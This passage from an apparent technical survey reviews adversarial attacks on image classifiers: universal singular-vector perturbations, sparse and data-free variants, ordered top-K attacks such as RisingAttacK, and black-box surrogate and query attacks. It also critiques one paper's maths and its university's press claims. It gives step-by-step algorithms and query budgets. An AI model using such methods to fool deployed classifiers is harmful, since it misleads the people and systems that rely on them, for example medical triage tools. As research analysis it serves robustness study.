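The number of images hardly mattered, and 16 were enough to fool VGG-19 on 56% of the test set. A pattern built from 32 images took about a minute to compute and fooled the network on roughly 60%. The DeepFool-based algorithm took about ten minutes with 128 images and reached only roughly 20%. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that it would need about 3,000 images to match their method.

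The choice of layer mattered more:

| Layer | VGG-16: singular value | VGG-16: fooled | VGG-19: singular value | VGG-19: fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of block 2 | 1,166 | 52% | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, first layer | 2,200 | 39% | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, second layer | 3,147 | 50% | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, third layer | 6,283 | 50% | 3,064 | 52% |

In both networks, the best pattern came from the layer with the smallest singular value of the four. So the singular value is a poor guide to which layer of a network to attack. One likely reason is that it depends on the scale of the layer's outputs. Multiplying those outputs by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten would make the singular value ten times larger without changing any prediction.

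Khrulkov and Oseledets instead see a rough link between singular values and fooling rates across networks. They report that singular values are generally largest in VGG-19, smaller in VGG-16 and much smaller in ResNet50, and that fooling rates follow the same order. But in all four layers above, VGG-16 has a larger value than VGG-19. The remaining gap, between the VGG networks and ResNet50, is weak evidence for their suggestion that the singular value could measure a network's robustness.

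Layers near the input generally gave better patterns than layers near the output. The patterns resemble pictures that researchers had made to show what edge-detecting units respond to, and Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the attack works by filling an image with false edges.

This would also explain why the patterns work on other networks, since most image classifiers learn to detect edges. The table shows the fooling rate of each network's best pattern on all three networks.

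| Tested on | Pattern from VGG-16 | Pattern from VGG-19 | Pattern from ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52% | 60% | 39% |
| VGG-19 | 48% | 60% | 38% |
| ResNet50 | 41% | 47% | 44% |

The pattern computed from VGG-19 fooled ResNet50 more often than the pattern computed from ResNet50 itself. All the patterns have the same size limit, so the method evidently failed to find the most damaging pattern for ResNet50, even with full access to its weights.

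### Changing a few pixels completely

In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024) added a step to the power iteration. After each round, they keep only the largest entries of the vector and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they keep until the pattern covers 5% of the pixels. They built the patterns from 256 images and let the chosen pixels change by the full brightness range. For comparison, they reran the original dense method with its usual limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale.

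| Network | Dense pattern | Sparse pattern | Sparse patterns made on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 50.1% | 94.6% | 76–98% |
| DenseNet161 | 34.3% | 89.1% | 75–94% |
| InceptionV3 | 27.9% | 85.0% | 41–64% |
| ViT | 26.0% | 52.5% | 17–58% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 34.4% | 37.1% | 15–41% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 13.5% | 15.2% | 9–15% |

The first two columns aren't directly comparable, because a dense pattern changes every pixel by about 4% of the range, while a sparse one changes only 5% of the pixels but scatters strong, easily visible specks over the picture. On four of the networks, though, the sparse attack matched the dense one by changing only 0.27% to 0.56% of the pixels. In a 224 by 224 photograph, 0.27% is about 135 pixels.

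The values in the last column depend far more on the network under attack than on the network used to make the pattern. Kuvshinova and colleagues say the pattern made on EfficientNetB0 looks like white noise. It fooled EfficientNetB0 on 37% of images but ResNet101 on 88%, so some networks may simply be vulnerable to specks. The main comparison has no column for randomly placed specks of the same number and strength, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the singular vectors.

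The results for q also differ from those of the 2017 experiments. Khrulkov and Oseledets got their best results on VGG-19 at about q = 5, but Kuvshinova and colleagues found that small values worked better for most networks, and all of their best sparse patterns used q = 1.

### Using the weights and no images

*Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models* (Yan and Tian, 2025) introduces an attack called IntriUAP, which uses the singular vectors of the network's weights. Because the weights, unlike the Jacobian, are the same for every image, the attack can be built without photographs.

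A network has linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights, and nonlinear layers. The common nonlinear layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, cannot increase the distance between two inputs. Only the linear layers can amplify a perturbation, each by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix. The product of these values is an upper bound on how much the whole network can amplify a perturbation.

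A real perturbation usually falls short of the bound, because the change that leaves one layer rarely points along the next layer's most sensitive direction. IntriUAP therefore optimizes one pattern for all the linear layers together. It passes a candidate pattern through these layers, takes the dot product of the change arriving at each layer with that layer's leading right singular vector, and adjusts the pattern to increase the sum of the absolute values. After each adjustment, it cuts the pattern back to the limit of 10.

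The table compares fooling rates for three methods with this same limit.

| Network | DeepFool-based, 10,000 images | Hidden-layer singular vectors, 64 images | IntriUAP, no images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 52% | 93.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 60% | 92.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | not tested | 60.4% |
| ResNet152 | 84.0% | not tested | 65.5% |

IntriUAP is very effective on the VGG networks, whose layers form a simple chain. It is much less effective on GoogLeNet and ResNet152, whose branches and shortcuts match the theory less closely. An earlier data-free method fooled GoogLeNet on 87.6% of images. The strongest attack using real images in Yan and Tian's comparison, a 2023 method, fooled every network they tested on between 92% and 98% of images.

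The search has to start from some input, and the best results came from one based on ImageNet's average colours, so they did use a little information from images. Starting from Gaussian noise instead lowered the rate from 93.4% to 86.0% on VGG-16 and from 65.5% to 50.5% on ResNet152.

The patterns carried over well between similar networks and less well otherwise. VGG-16's pattern fooled VGG-19 on 82% of images but ResNet152 on 36%.

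Because the method treats each layer separately, an attacker can also run it with access to only part of the network. Yan and Tian write in their abstract that having access to only half the linear layers lowers the success rate by only 4%. This holds for GoogLeNet and for AlexNet, where the rate fell from 94.0% to 90.0%, but on VGG-16 it fell from 93.4% to 67.1%.

### What universality costs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool to fit a perturbation to each image, and these perturbations averaged only 0.27% of the image's Euclidean length for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. Their universal perturbations had a length of 2,000, about 4% of the average image's 50,000, so they were roughly 15 and 21 times longer than the DeepFool ones. Even at that length, they fooled only 86% of images on CaffeNet and 82% on GoogLeNet.

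The boundaries around different images share directions, so a single perturbation that works on many images can be much shorter than it would otherwise have to be. If n images each needed a change of length r, with all the changes at right angles to one another, the shortest single change that took every image across its boundary would be the sum of all n, with length √n × r. For 50,000 images, that would be 224 times the length of a single-image perturbation.

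Universal patterns also tend to do less damage than single-image attacks. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, ran several attacks of both kinds on the same networks. MoCoV3, a ResNet50 that learned its features without labels, lost 54% of its accuracy to single-image attacks and 38% to universal ones. The best universal attacks now fool more than 90% of images on undefended networks with a perturbation limit of 10, so in that setting being more visible is a bigger drawback than doing less damage.

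The attacker also cannot choose which wrong label the classifier assigns, because all the methods above are untargeted. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their universal patterns sent most images to a few "dominant" labels, which they had not specified. These labels may dominate because their classes occupy large regions of image space.

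## RisingAttacK: controlling a classifier's ranked predictions

An ordered top-K attack lets the attacker choose the first K classes in the classifier's ranking and their order. With K = 3, for example, the attacker could make a classifier rank car first, tree second and table third for a photograph of a dog. Unlike a universal perturbation, the attack requires a new computation for every image.

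RisingAttacK is an ordered top-K attack that needs the network's weights. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu tested it on four ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (2025). It made the classifier rank 20 randomly chosen classes first, in the required order, in 83% to 99.6% of attempts, depending on the network.

### Why order makes the problem harder

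An attacker who lists K of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in a chosen order must satisfy 999 comparisons between logits. K − 1 of these are between neighbouring targets on the list, and the other 1,000 − K are between the last target and each class outside the list.

In the toy classifier, cat has a logit of 3.0, dog 2.7 and fox 1.0. Suppose the attacker wants fox first and dog second, which leaves cat last. Each requirement has its own row difference and its own gap to close:

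| Requirement | Row difference | Gap | Shortest change that closes this gap alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox above dog | (1, −1, −2, 1) | 1.7 | 0.64 |
| Dog above cat | (−3, 3, 1, −1) | 0.3 | 0.07 |

The shortest change that closes both gaps is (−0.26, 0.26, −0.95, 0.33). Its length is 1.07, well above 0.71, the sum of the lengths of the shortest changes that close each gap separately. The requirements conflict because the shortest change that lifts fox level with dog also drops dog another 2.19 behind cat. An image with only four values offers few ways to avoid such conflicts. A photograph has 150,528 values, but a list of 20 classes also adds many more requirements.

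### From a loss function to exact constraints

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, posed the problem after measuring how the true label ranks when an ordinary targeted attack succeeds. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on ResNet-50 with up to 1,000 optimisation steps in each of nine runs. The attack produced the chosen label every time, but the true label fell only to rank 2.6 on average. It stayed in the top five for 87% of images, so a system that uses the top five predictions would usually still find the right answer.

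Their solution, adversarial distillation, starts from an ideal set of logits. The first target gets 10, the second 9.7, the third 9.4 and so on. Every other class gets at most about 1, with higher values for classes whose names are closer in meaning to the targets. Softmax converts them into ideal probabilities. The attack then takes gradient steps to reduce a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the difference between the classifier's probabilities and the ideal ones. The name comes from network distillation, in which one network is trained to match the probabilities of another.

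Matching a whole set of probabilities fixes the gaps between targets and the ranking of the classes outside the list, though the task specifies neither. Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023) made this objection in *QuadAttacK*, along with a related one to a second loss from 2020, an extension of Carlini and Wagner's. Suppose the targets are classes 2, 3 and 1, in that order, and the current ranking is 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The targets are already in the right order, so only classes 4 and 5 need to move down. But the loss raises all three targets equally and has no term to preserve their order, so the next ranking could be 1, 3, 2, 4, 5.

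QuadAttacK uses the comparisons directly as constraints instead of replacing them with a loss. The last layer of these classifiers is linear, so each logit is a weighted sum of the features, the numbers that the preceding layers compute from the image. Finding the smallest change to the features that produces the required order is therefore a quadratic programme (minimising a squared length under linear constraints), which standard solvers can solve exactly. QuadAttacK then takes one gradient step on the image to bring its features closer to that solution, and repeats both steps.

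With a single run of 60 steps on ResNet-50, QuadAttacK succeeded in 99.8% of attempts at K = 10, compared with 10.0% for adversarial distillation. At K = 15, QuadAttacK succeeded in 94% of attempts and distillation in none, but QuadAttacK's success rate fell to 25% at K = 20. Solving the quadratic programme made each step about 13 times slower than a distillation step.

The weakness of this approach is that it minimises the size of the change to the features rather than the change to the image. Many nonlinear layers separate the two, so a small change to the features may require a large change to the image.

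### How RisingAttacK chooses a step

RisingAttacK solves the quadratic programme for the image itself. It first linearises the whole network around the current image, which turns each comparison into a linear constraint on the change δ. Together the constraints are

Aδ ≤ b

Each row of the adversarial Jacobian, A, is the Jacobian row of a class that should rank lower minus the row of the class that should rank directly above it. The matching entry of b is the current lead of the class that should rank higher, which is negative if the order is wrong. In the toy example, A has the rows (−1, 1, 2, −1) and (3, −3, −1, 1), and b is (−1.7, −0.3). The attack requires the shortest δ that satisfies the constraints.

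#### Condensing the constraints

A full set of 999 constraints would require all 1,000 rows of the Jacobian at every step. RisingAttacK keeps only the K target logits, the 5K highest logits outside the list, and one number that summarises the rest. For K = 20, this makes 121 numbers, although the paper's example gives 101, which doesn't fit its formula. The summary is an average of the remaining logits, weighted by their softmax probabilities so that the highest ones dominate. This average cannot exceed the highest remaining logit, so a constraint on it alone could let a class rank above the last target. Keeping the top 5K separately makes this unlikely.

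As printed, the condensed system requires each of the 121 numbers to exceed the next. This forces the 100 classes outside the list that keep their own rows to stay in their current order, which doesn't help the attack and may require a larger perturbation. The QuadAttacK paper found the same fault in distillation. Comparing the last target with each of the numbers after it would avoid this and use the same number of rows.

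#### Solving in a small space

For K = 20, A has 120 rows and 150,528 columns, so its singular value decomposition gives at most 120 directions with a nonzero singular value. Any part of δ outside those directions lengthens the perturbation without changing the linearised constraints, so the shortest δ lies entirely within them. The solver therefore has to find 120 weights instead of 150,528 pixel changes. The attack's name comes from these directions, which are **ri**ght **sing**ular vectors of A.

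The universal attacks of Khrulkov and Oseledets use only the direction that changes the outputs most, but RisingAttacK can move mostly along other directions. In the toy example, the singular values are 4.96 and 1.55, and the solution moves 0.10 along the stronger direction and 1.07 along the weaker one. The stronger direction mainly changes dog relative to cat, which is the smaller gap.

#### Clipping and choosing an anchor

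The solution often contains a few very large pixel changes. Paniagua and colleagues suspect that the linear approximation is inaccurate at those pixels, and found that capping the changes did not reduce the solution's overall quality. The attack sets the cap at the 99.5th percentile of the absolute changes, which affects about 750 of the 150,528 values. It then clips any pixel value outside the legal range to the nearest limit.

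RisingAttacK measures the length of the change from the original image unless too many steps have passed since the last success, in which case it measures from the current image. Measuring from the original minimises the total change, which is the goal, but it can be slow to produce the required ranking. Measuring from the current image gets there faster but can leave unnecessary changes in place.

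### An error in the printed derivation

The reduction to 120 unknowns is sound, but the formula that the paper prints for it is not. The decomposition writes A as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the right singular vectors, Σ holds the singular values, and the columns of U are the matching directions in the space of score differences. If ε holds the weights on the right singular vectors, the constraints become

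UΣε ≤ b

Paniagua and colleagues then multiply both sides by Uᵀ to get Σε ≤ Uᵀb. This step is valid for equations but not for inequalities, because it adds and subtracts them. For example, if p ≤ 1 and q ≤ −1, p − q can be arbitrarily large.

An example with two constraints shows the consequences. Suppose both singular values are 1, b is (1, −1), and U has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), each divided by √2. Then Uᵀb is (0, 1.41), and the printed problem is to find the shortest ε with ε₁ ≤ 0 and ε₂ ≤ 1.41. The answer is zero, so the attack would leave the image unchanged. This violates the second original constraint, which requires a value of −1 or less, because an unchanged image gives 0. The correct answer is ε = (−0.71, 0.71), which has length 1.

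The printed formula's answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of signs. Reversing the signs of a right singular vector and its partner in U leaves A unchanged, so the decomposition doesn't determine them. If we reverse the second pair in this example, the formula gives a change of length 1.41, which satisfies both constraints but is 41% longer than necessary. In the example with cat, dog and fox, the formula gives the right answer for one of the four possible sign choices and fails for the other three.

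Leaving U in the constraint fixes the problem. The solver still has 120 unknowns and 120 linear constraints, and the solution is still a combination of right singular vectors, as the paper's title claims. The published equations and results don't show which version the released code solves. The faulty version could also produce high success rates, since it sometimes returns a usable step and the attack tries again with a new Jacobian.

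Two smaller details in the paper's equations also need correcting. The paper adds the margin that keeps neighbouring classes apart to b, which would loosen the constraints unless the margin is negative. QuadAttacK's formula subtracts its margin. The equations take the Jacobian at the anchor, but if the anchor is the original image, every step would repeat the same calculation, so the attack presumably takes the Jacobian at the current image.

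#### What the singular vectors add

The right singular vectors with nonzero singular values span the same space as the rows of A, so any combination of these vectors is also a combination of differences between Jacobian rows. The steps of DeepFool and of unsigned gradient attacks are combinations of this kind too. The singular vectors are convenient coordinates, but a solver could find the same solution from the dot products between the rows of A. RisingAttacK's main advance is that it chooses the weights of the combination by taking every ranking constraint into account at once.

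The final perturbation is only approximately a combination of singular vectors. Clipping moves it out of their span, and when each step starts from the current image, the perturbation is a sum of combinations from different Jacobians.

### Results on four classifiers

Paniagua and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one per class, that all four networks classified correctly. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. ViT-B and DEiT-B are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate them to one another. The researchers drew five random lists of 30 target classes and used the first K classes of each list, giving 5,000 attempts per network for each K. If an image's true class was on the list, they replaced that class with another. An attempt counted as a success only if the network ranked all K classes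 in the right order.

The table gives success rates after 60 steps, with QuadAttacK first and RisingAttacK second.

| K | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DEiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 99.9% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93.9% | 100% / 97.9% |
| 5 | 99.7% / 95.6% | 100% / 99.9% | 99.8% / 57.1% | 99.8% / 99.9% |
| 10 | 98.7% / 99.4% | 99.9% / 100% | 91.3% / 99.4% | 97.6% / 100% |
| 20 | 83.4% / 83.1% | 83.4% / 98.1% | 78.3% / 98.6% | 96.1% / 99.6% |
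| 30 | 20.8% / 66.4% | 0% / 40.7% | 32.7% / 95.3% | 6.4% / 51.5% |

RisingAttacK succeeded more often than QuadAttacK mainly on long lists. On short lists, QuadAttacK succeeded at least as often in most cases, but RisingAttacK's perturbations were much smaller. On ResNet-50 at K = 1, their average Euclidean length was 0.61, compared with 1.44 for QuadAttacK. At K = 20, where the two attacks succeeded about equally often, the lengths were 3.75 and 10.09. On ViT-B at K = 30, the perturbations were about the same length (9.73 for RisingAttacK and 9.67 for QuadAttacK), but RisingAttacK succeeded nearly three times as often.

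These lengths come from the column that the paper labels ℓ1. The paper must have swapped its ℓ1 and ℓ2 labels, because a perturbation's ℓ1 norm can never be smaller than its ℓ2 norm, yet the column labelled ℓ2 contains the larger values, in the hundreds and thousands. The QuadAttacK paper has the large values in the ℓ1 column.

Reducing the number of steps from 60 to 30 lowered RisingAttacK's success rate on ResNet-50 at K = 20 from 83.1% to 6.7%, and QuadAttacK's from 83.4% to 9.8%.

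QuadAttacK's success rates also differ widely between the two papers. On ResNet-50 at K = 20 with 60 steps, it succeeded in 25% of attempts in the 2023 paper and 83% in the 2025 paper. The papers used weights from different software packages, which may well explain the gap, since two networks of the same design can differ in how easy they are to attack. The same research group developed both attacks and ran both comparisons.

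#### The failure on ViT-B

The oddest result is on ViT-B, where RisingAttacK succeeded in only 57% of attempts at K = 5 but 99% at K = 10. The target lists overlap, so if the classifier ranks all ten target classes in the right order, it also ranks the first five correctly. Except for the few images whose true class required a replacement, an attacker could therefore get about 99% success at K = 5 by running the attack with K = 10. The perturbations would have an average length of 1.99, still shorter than QuadAttacK's 3.64 at K = 5.

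Success is clearly possible with these images and targets, so the low rate reflects a problem with the algorithm or its settings. More steps may not fix it, because the attack did slightly better with 30 steps (59.8%) than with 60. Paniagua and colleagues do not explain the result. The same thing happens to a lesser degree on ResNet-50, where the success rate is higher at K = 25 (84.2%) than at K = 20.

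#### Which targets are hard

Zhang and Wu found that classes far from the true one, in meaning or in the network's scores, were harder to reach. To test this for both newer attacks, Paniagua and colleagues targeted each image's K lowest-ranked classes, with the very lowest in first place. At K = 30, RisingAttacK's success rate fell from 66% to 53% on ResNet-50. It rose on the other three networks, from 41% to 85% on DenseNet-121, from 95% to almost 100% on ViT-B, and from 52% to 99% on DEiT-B. Paniagua and colleagues called this counterintuitive. It means that a class's low initial score does not reliably predict how hard it is to bring that class to the top of a long list.

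### A figure of merit that rewards failure

Comparing attacks on both success rate and perturbation size is awkward, so Paniagua and colleagues combined them into one number. Their figure of merit is

(success rate of RisingAttacK / success rate of QuadAttacK) × (average of the three size ratios)

Each size ratio divides QuadAttacK's average perturbation size by RisingAttacK's in one of three norms: ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A result above 1 means that RisingAttacK is better overall. For ViT-B at K = 5, the ratios are 3.86, 3.13 and 2.25, and the calculation is

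(0.571 / 0.998) × (3.86 + 3.13 + 2.25) / 3 ≈ 0.572 × 3.08 ≈ 1.76

RisingAttacK failed in 43% of attempts and QuadAttacK in 0.2%, yet RisingAttacK's score is 1.76 times better. Few attackers would agree with that ranking, because a small perturbation is useless if the attack fails.

The average sizes also come from different sets of images, because they include only successful attacks. If an attack tends to fail on harder images, its average covers mostly easy ones, which need smaller changes. Paniagua and colleagues note that sizes are comparable only when success rates are similar, but their formula combines them regardless.

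The figure also becomes meaningless when one attack almost never works. For ViT-B at K = 20 with 30 steps, it is 1,611 because QuadAttacK succeeded in only two of 5,000 attempts. The claim that RisingAttacK consistently outperforms QuadAttacK depends on this measure. By success rate alone, QuadAttacK did better at 60 steps in several of the tests with shorter lists.

### Speed

On ResNet-50 at K = 1, RisingAttacK took 0.6 seconds per image and QuadAttacK took 5.3. RisingAttacK was slower for long lists, taking 6.7 seconds at K = 20 and 17.0 at K = 30, while QuadAttacK took 3.4 seconds at both. On ViT-B at K = 30, RisingAttacK took 43.4 seconds and QuadAttacK took 5.2.

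Most of this time goes into computing the Jacobian. With 30 targets, RisingAttacK computes 181 rows of it at each step, or 10,860 rows over 60 steps. Paniagua and colleagues attribute the slowness to their current implementation. They did not test whether fewer than 5K extra classes would be enough.

When the attacks are compared after equal numbers of steps, RisingAttacK therefore gets about eight times as much computing time on ViT-B at K = 30. QuadAttacK might have done better with the same amount of time. In the 2023 experiments, Paniagua and colleagues also ran QuadAttacK nine times for 60 steps each, with a different balance between success and perturbation size in each run. On ViT-B at K = 10, this raised its success rate from 85% to 98% and reduced the average length of its perturbations from 5.08 to 3.33.

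RisingAttacK's efficiency is much clearer at K = 10 on ResNet-50, where it took 3.4 seconds, against 3.7 for a single run of QuadAttacK, and produced perturbations less than a third as large.

### How visible the changes are

Paniagua and colleagues call a perturbation imperceptible if its largest change is below 8/255, but they did not test whether viewers could see the changes. By the 8/255 standard, the average perturbation was imperceptible up to K = 20 on ResNet-50 and DEiT-B, K = 15 on ViT-B and K = 10 on DenseNet-121.

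Redgrave and Czajka found that people often notice perturbations at that limit, but RisingAttacK's are probably harder to see. Redgrave and Czajka tested attacks that tend to push many values to the limit. With RisingAttacK on ResNet-50 at K = 20, the largest change averaged about 7/255, but the mean change per value was less than 2/255. At K = 30, the largest change ranged from 13/255 on ResNet-50 to 27/255 on DenseNet-121, well above the usual limit.

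Some of the perturbations may be too small to survive in an ordinary image file, which stores pixel values as whole numbers. At K = 1 on ViT-B, the mean change was about 0.16 of the step between adjacent values. Saving the image rounds away any change smaller than half a step, and a mean of 0.16 implies that at least two-thirds of the changes are that small. The attack treats pixel values as continuous, and the paper reports no test on rounded images. An attacker who can feed values directly into the network avoids this problem.

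### Who needs a ranked list

Ordered attacks matter most when a later step uses more than the top-ranked prediction. In 2023, Paniagua and colleagues gave the hypothetical example of a tool that sorts patients into seven levels of cancer risk. An attacker who wanted to delay treatment could replace "very high risk" with the ranking moderate, low, minimal. A jumbled ranking, such as low, very high, minimal, would be more likely to raise suspicion.

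The experiments don't test this kind of deception. One of the random lists begins with mask, analog clock, slide rule and Siberian husky, which would look strange to anyone who read it. A successful ordered attack also always changes the first prediction, because the true class is never on the target list. This contradicts Paniagua and colleagues' other argument, that ordered attacks evade simple detectors that check whether the first prediction has changed.

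The RisingAttacK paper also says that security evaluations now recommend testing more than the first prediction, and it cites NIST SP 800-226, *Guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in March 2025. Differential privacy adds random noise to published results so that they reveal little about any one person in the data. In that field, top-K selection means publishing the most common items in a dataset, such as the most frequent diagnoses, without exposing individuals.

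Even by the paper's own account, the NIST discussion is about whether a ranking survives noise that a data holder adds to protect privacy. An attacker changing a photograph to control a classifier's ranking is a different problem, so the citation doesn't support the claim about security tests. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu repeat the claim in *RisingAttacK*, the slides for their conference talk, without mentioning that the NIST document is about privacy.

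### What the university announced

North Carolina State University, where the research took place, made much broader claims. Its press release, *New Attack Can Make AI ‘See’ Whatever You Want*, describes RisingAttacK as effective against "all of the most widely used AI computer vision systems". A university feature article from October 2025, *Rising to a New Challenge*, calls the four networks the most common vision systems "on the market".

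The experiments used freely available versions of these four widely used network designs, trained on ImageNet. A company building a product to read road signs or X-rays would normally retrain such a network on its own images and classes, and add other software around it. The mathematics applies to any classifier with a usable Jacobian, so the attack would probably also work on an undefended X-ray classifier if the attacker had its weights. But the experiments didn't include X-rays, road-sign classifiers or networks trained to resist attacks.

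The experiments also included no object detector, a program that finds and marks objects such as cars or pedestrians in a scene. The press release gives the example of a car that a person can see but the AI cannot. Hiding an object from a detector is a different task from rearranging the labels of a whole photograph. The release also says the attack can influence any of the "top 20 or 30 targets" a system was trained to identify. In the experiments, 20 and 30 are the lengths of the lists, which the attacker can fill from all 1,000 classes except the true one.

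The nearest equivalents in RisingAttacK of what NC State calls "key features" are the right singular vectors of the adversarial Jacobian. Each is a pattern over the whole image, and its singular value measures how sensitive the classifier is to changes along that pattern. According to NC State, the program first identifies all the visual features in an image, then determines which matter most for the attacker's goal and how sensitive the system is to changes in them. This description suggests a search for recognisable parts, such as a car's wheels, but the algorithm has no such step.

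RisingAttacK minimises the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Unlike the saliency map attack, it doesn't limit the number of altered pixels, although the release also says that it makes the fewest possible changes to an image.

All of these results also require the network's weights, and the RisingAttacK experiments did not test whether the perturbations transfer to other networks. Paniagua and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that QuadAttacK's perturbations do not transfer easily. RisingAttacK's smaller perturbations may not transfer any better, since *Investigating Top k White Box and Transferable Black Box Attack* (2022) reports that stronger attacks are more transferable.

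## Attacking a classifier without seeing inside it

Most of the attacks described so far need the target's weights, which companies normally keep secret when they run a classifier on their own servers. An outsider can still get a substitute for the target's Jacobian by computing the Jacobian of a surrogate network or by measuring how the target's scores change between queries.

### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

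*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who sees only the label that the target classifier assigns to each image. The attacker doesn't know the target's design and has no large collection of training images.

Such an attacker can label images by sending them to the target, but has to decide which images to send. Papernot and colleagues tried picking new points with Gaussian noise, and the surrogate failed to learn from them. They then used the surrogate's own Jacobian to choose the images:

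1. Collect a small set of images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Send them to the target and record the labels.
3. Train the surrogate on the labelled images.
4. Use the surrogate's Jacobian to make one new image from each image in the set, and add the new images to the set.
5. Repeat from step 2, sending only the new images.

After a few rounds, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack on the surrogate and sends the resulting images to the target. Step 4, called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, follows the formula

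Sᵣ₊₁ = Sᵣ ∪ {x + λ · sign(row y of J(x)) : x in Sᵣ}

Here Sᵣ is the set after r rounds, y is the label the target gave image x, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In this paper, J holds the derivatives of the surrogate's probabilities rather than of its logits.

Suppose the surrogate is the toy classifier with the classes cat, dog and fox. Every value of an image is 0.5, and the target labels the image "cat". The signs of the cat row of the surrogate's Jacobian are (1, −1, −1, 1), so changing each value by 0.1 in the direction of its sign gives the new image (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The attacker sends this image to the target and retrains the surrogate with the label it returns.

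This step is the reverse of an FGSM step. It raises the surrogate's cat logit from 3.0 to 3.4 and lowers the dog logit from 2.7 to 2.3, so the new image lies further from the boundary between them. The opposite step gives (0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4), which the surrogate classifies as a dog. If the target still classifies that image as a cat, the attacker has found an error in the surrogate's boundary.

Papernot and colleagues got better surrogates by reversing the sign of λ every few rounds. After nine rounds, a surrogate network agreed with its target on 89% of test digits, compared with 78% when the sign stayed the same. They suggest this helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixel values out of range. In the toy example, only the reversed steps lead toward the surrogate's boundary, which may be another reason.

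The set doubles in every round, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To slow this growth, the attacker can let the set double for s rounds and then add only k new images per round, each made from a randomly chosen image. Starting from N images, the total after r rounds is

N × 2ˢ + k × (r − s)

With N = 100, s = 3 and k = 400, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400.

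### The tests on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot and colleagues uploaded MNIST digits to three online services, which trained classifiers on them automatically. They then attacked these classifiers with 10,000 test digits, which they had altered by running FGSM on surrogate models with ε = 0.3. The surrogates were either neural networks or logistic regressions, which are linear models without hidden layers.

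| Service | Accuracy before attack | Surrogate | Queries | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 95% | Network, from 150 MNIST digits | 9,600 | 84.2% |
| MetaMind | 95% | Network, from 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | 78.7% |
| Amazon | 92% | Logistic regression | 800 | 96.2% |
| Amazon | 92% | Network | 6,400 | 96.8% |
| Google | 92% | Logistic regression | 800 | 88.9% |
| Google | 92% | Network | 6,400 | 97.2% |
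| Google | 92% | Logistic regression, with both refinements | 2,000 | 97.7% |

The paper doesn't state the 9,600 queries in the top row, but doubling 150 images six times gives that number.

The perturbations were large. An ε of 0.3 is about 77 steps on the 0–255 scale, nearly ten times the 8/255 limit common for photographs. Smaller perturbations worked much less often. On a digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, the attack succeeded on 85% of images at ε = 0.5 but 22% at ε = 0.25.

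The targets ran on commercial servers, but the researchers had created them for the experiment, and reading MNIST digits is easy. Amazon's classifier was itself a logistic regression, according to the company's documentation. Any wrong label counted as a success, including on the 5% to 8% of digits that the classifiers misread without any attack.

The surrogate doesn't need to be accurate. The one trained from hand-drawn digits classified only 67% of the MNIST test images correctly, yet its perturbations worked nearly as well as those from a surrogate with 81% accuracy. The surrogate's design matters more than Papernot and colleagues suggest when they call its effect limited. At ε = 0.4, their success rates ranged from 43% to 66% across eight designs that differed from the target's, compared with 76% for a surrogate with the same design as the target.

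An attack computed on a surrogate can fool the target more often than the same attack computed on the target's own weights. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit network to resist FGSM perturbations with ε = 0.15, then attacked it at ε = 0.3. FGSM fooled the network on 10% of images when computed on its own weights and on 39% when computed on a surrogate. The training had made the network's gradients less useful for finding adversarial perturbations, but the network was still vulnerable to them. Training with ε = 0.3 instead reduced the surrogate attack's success rate to 1.3%.

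### EigenBA: querying along singular vectors

Many trained networks are free to download, so an attacker may not need to train a surrogate. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2022) introduced EigenBA, which uses a downloaded network to choose which changes to an image to test on the target. The attack requires the target to return probabilities.

The surrogate and target networks may classify an image differently or even have different classes, so EigenBA does not use the surrogate's predictions. It computes the Jacobian of a hidden layer, as Khrulkov and Oseledets did for universal perturbations, and takes the right singular vectors with the largest singular values.

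EigenBA then tests the vectors one at a time. It subtracts a small step along the vector from the image and queries the target. If the probability of the true class falls, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise it tries adding the step, and it drops the vector if the probability still doesn't fall. Each vector requires one or two queries. After a fixed number of vectors, EigenBA computes a new Jacobian at the altered image. In a targeted attack, it keeps the changes that raise the probability of the chosen class.

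Zhou and colleagues prove that these vectors give the largest expected effect for a fixed number of queries. The proof assumes that the target's output depends on the image only through the surrogate's hidden features, and that the attacker has no information about which features matter. In the earlier example with singular values of 5, 3 and 0, a query along the third vector would be wasted because it wouldn't change the features. A real target also responds to features that the surrogate lacks, so the proof doesn't guarantee that these vectors are the best choice against it.

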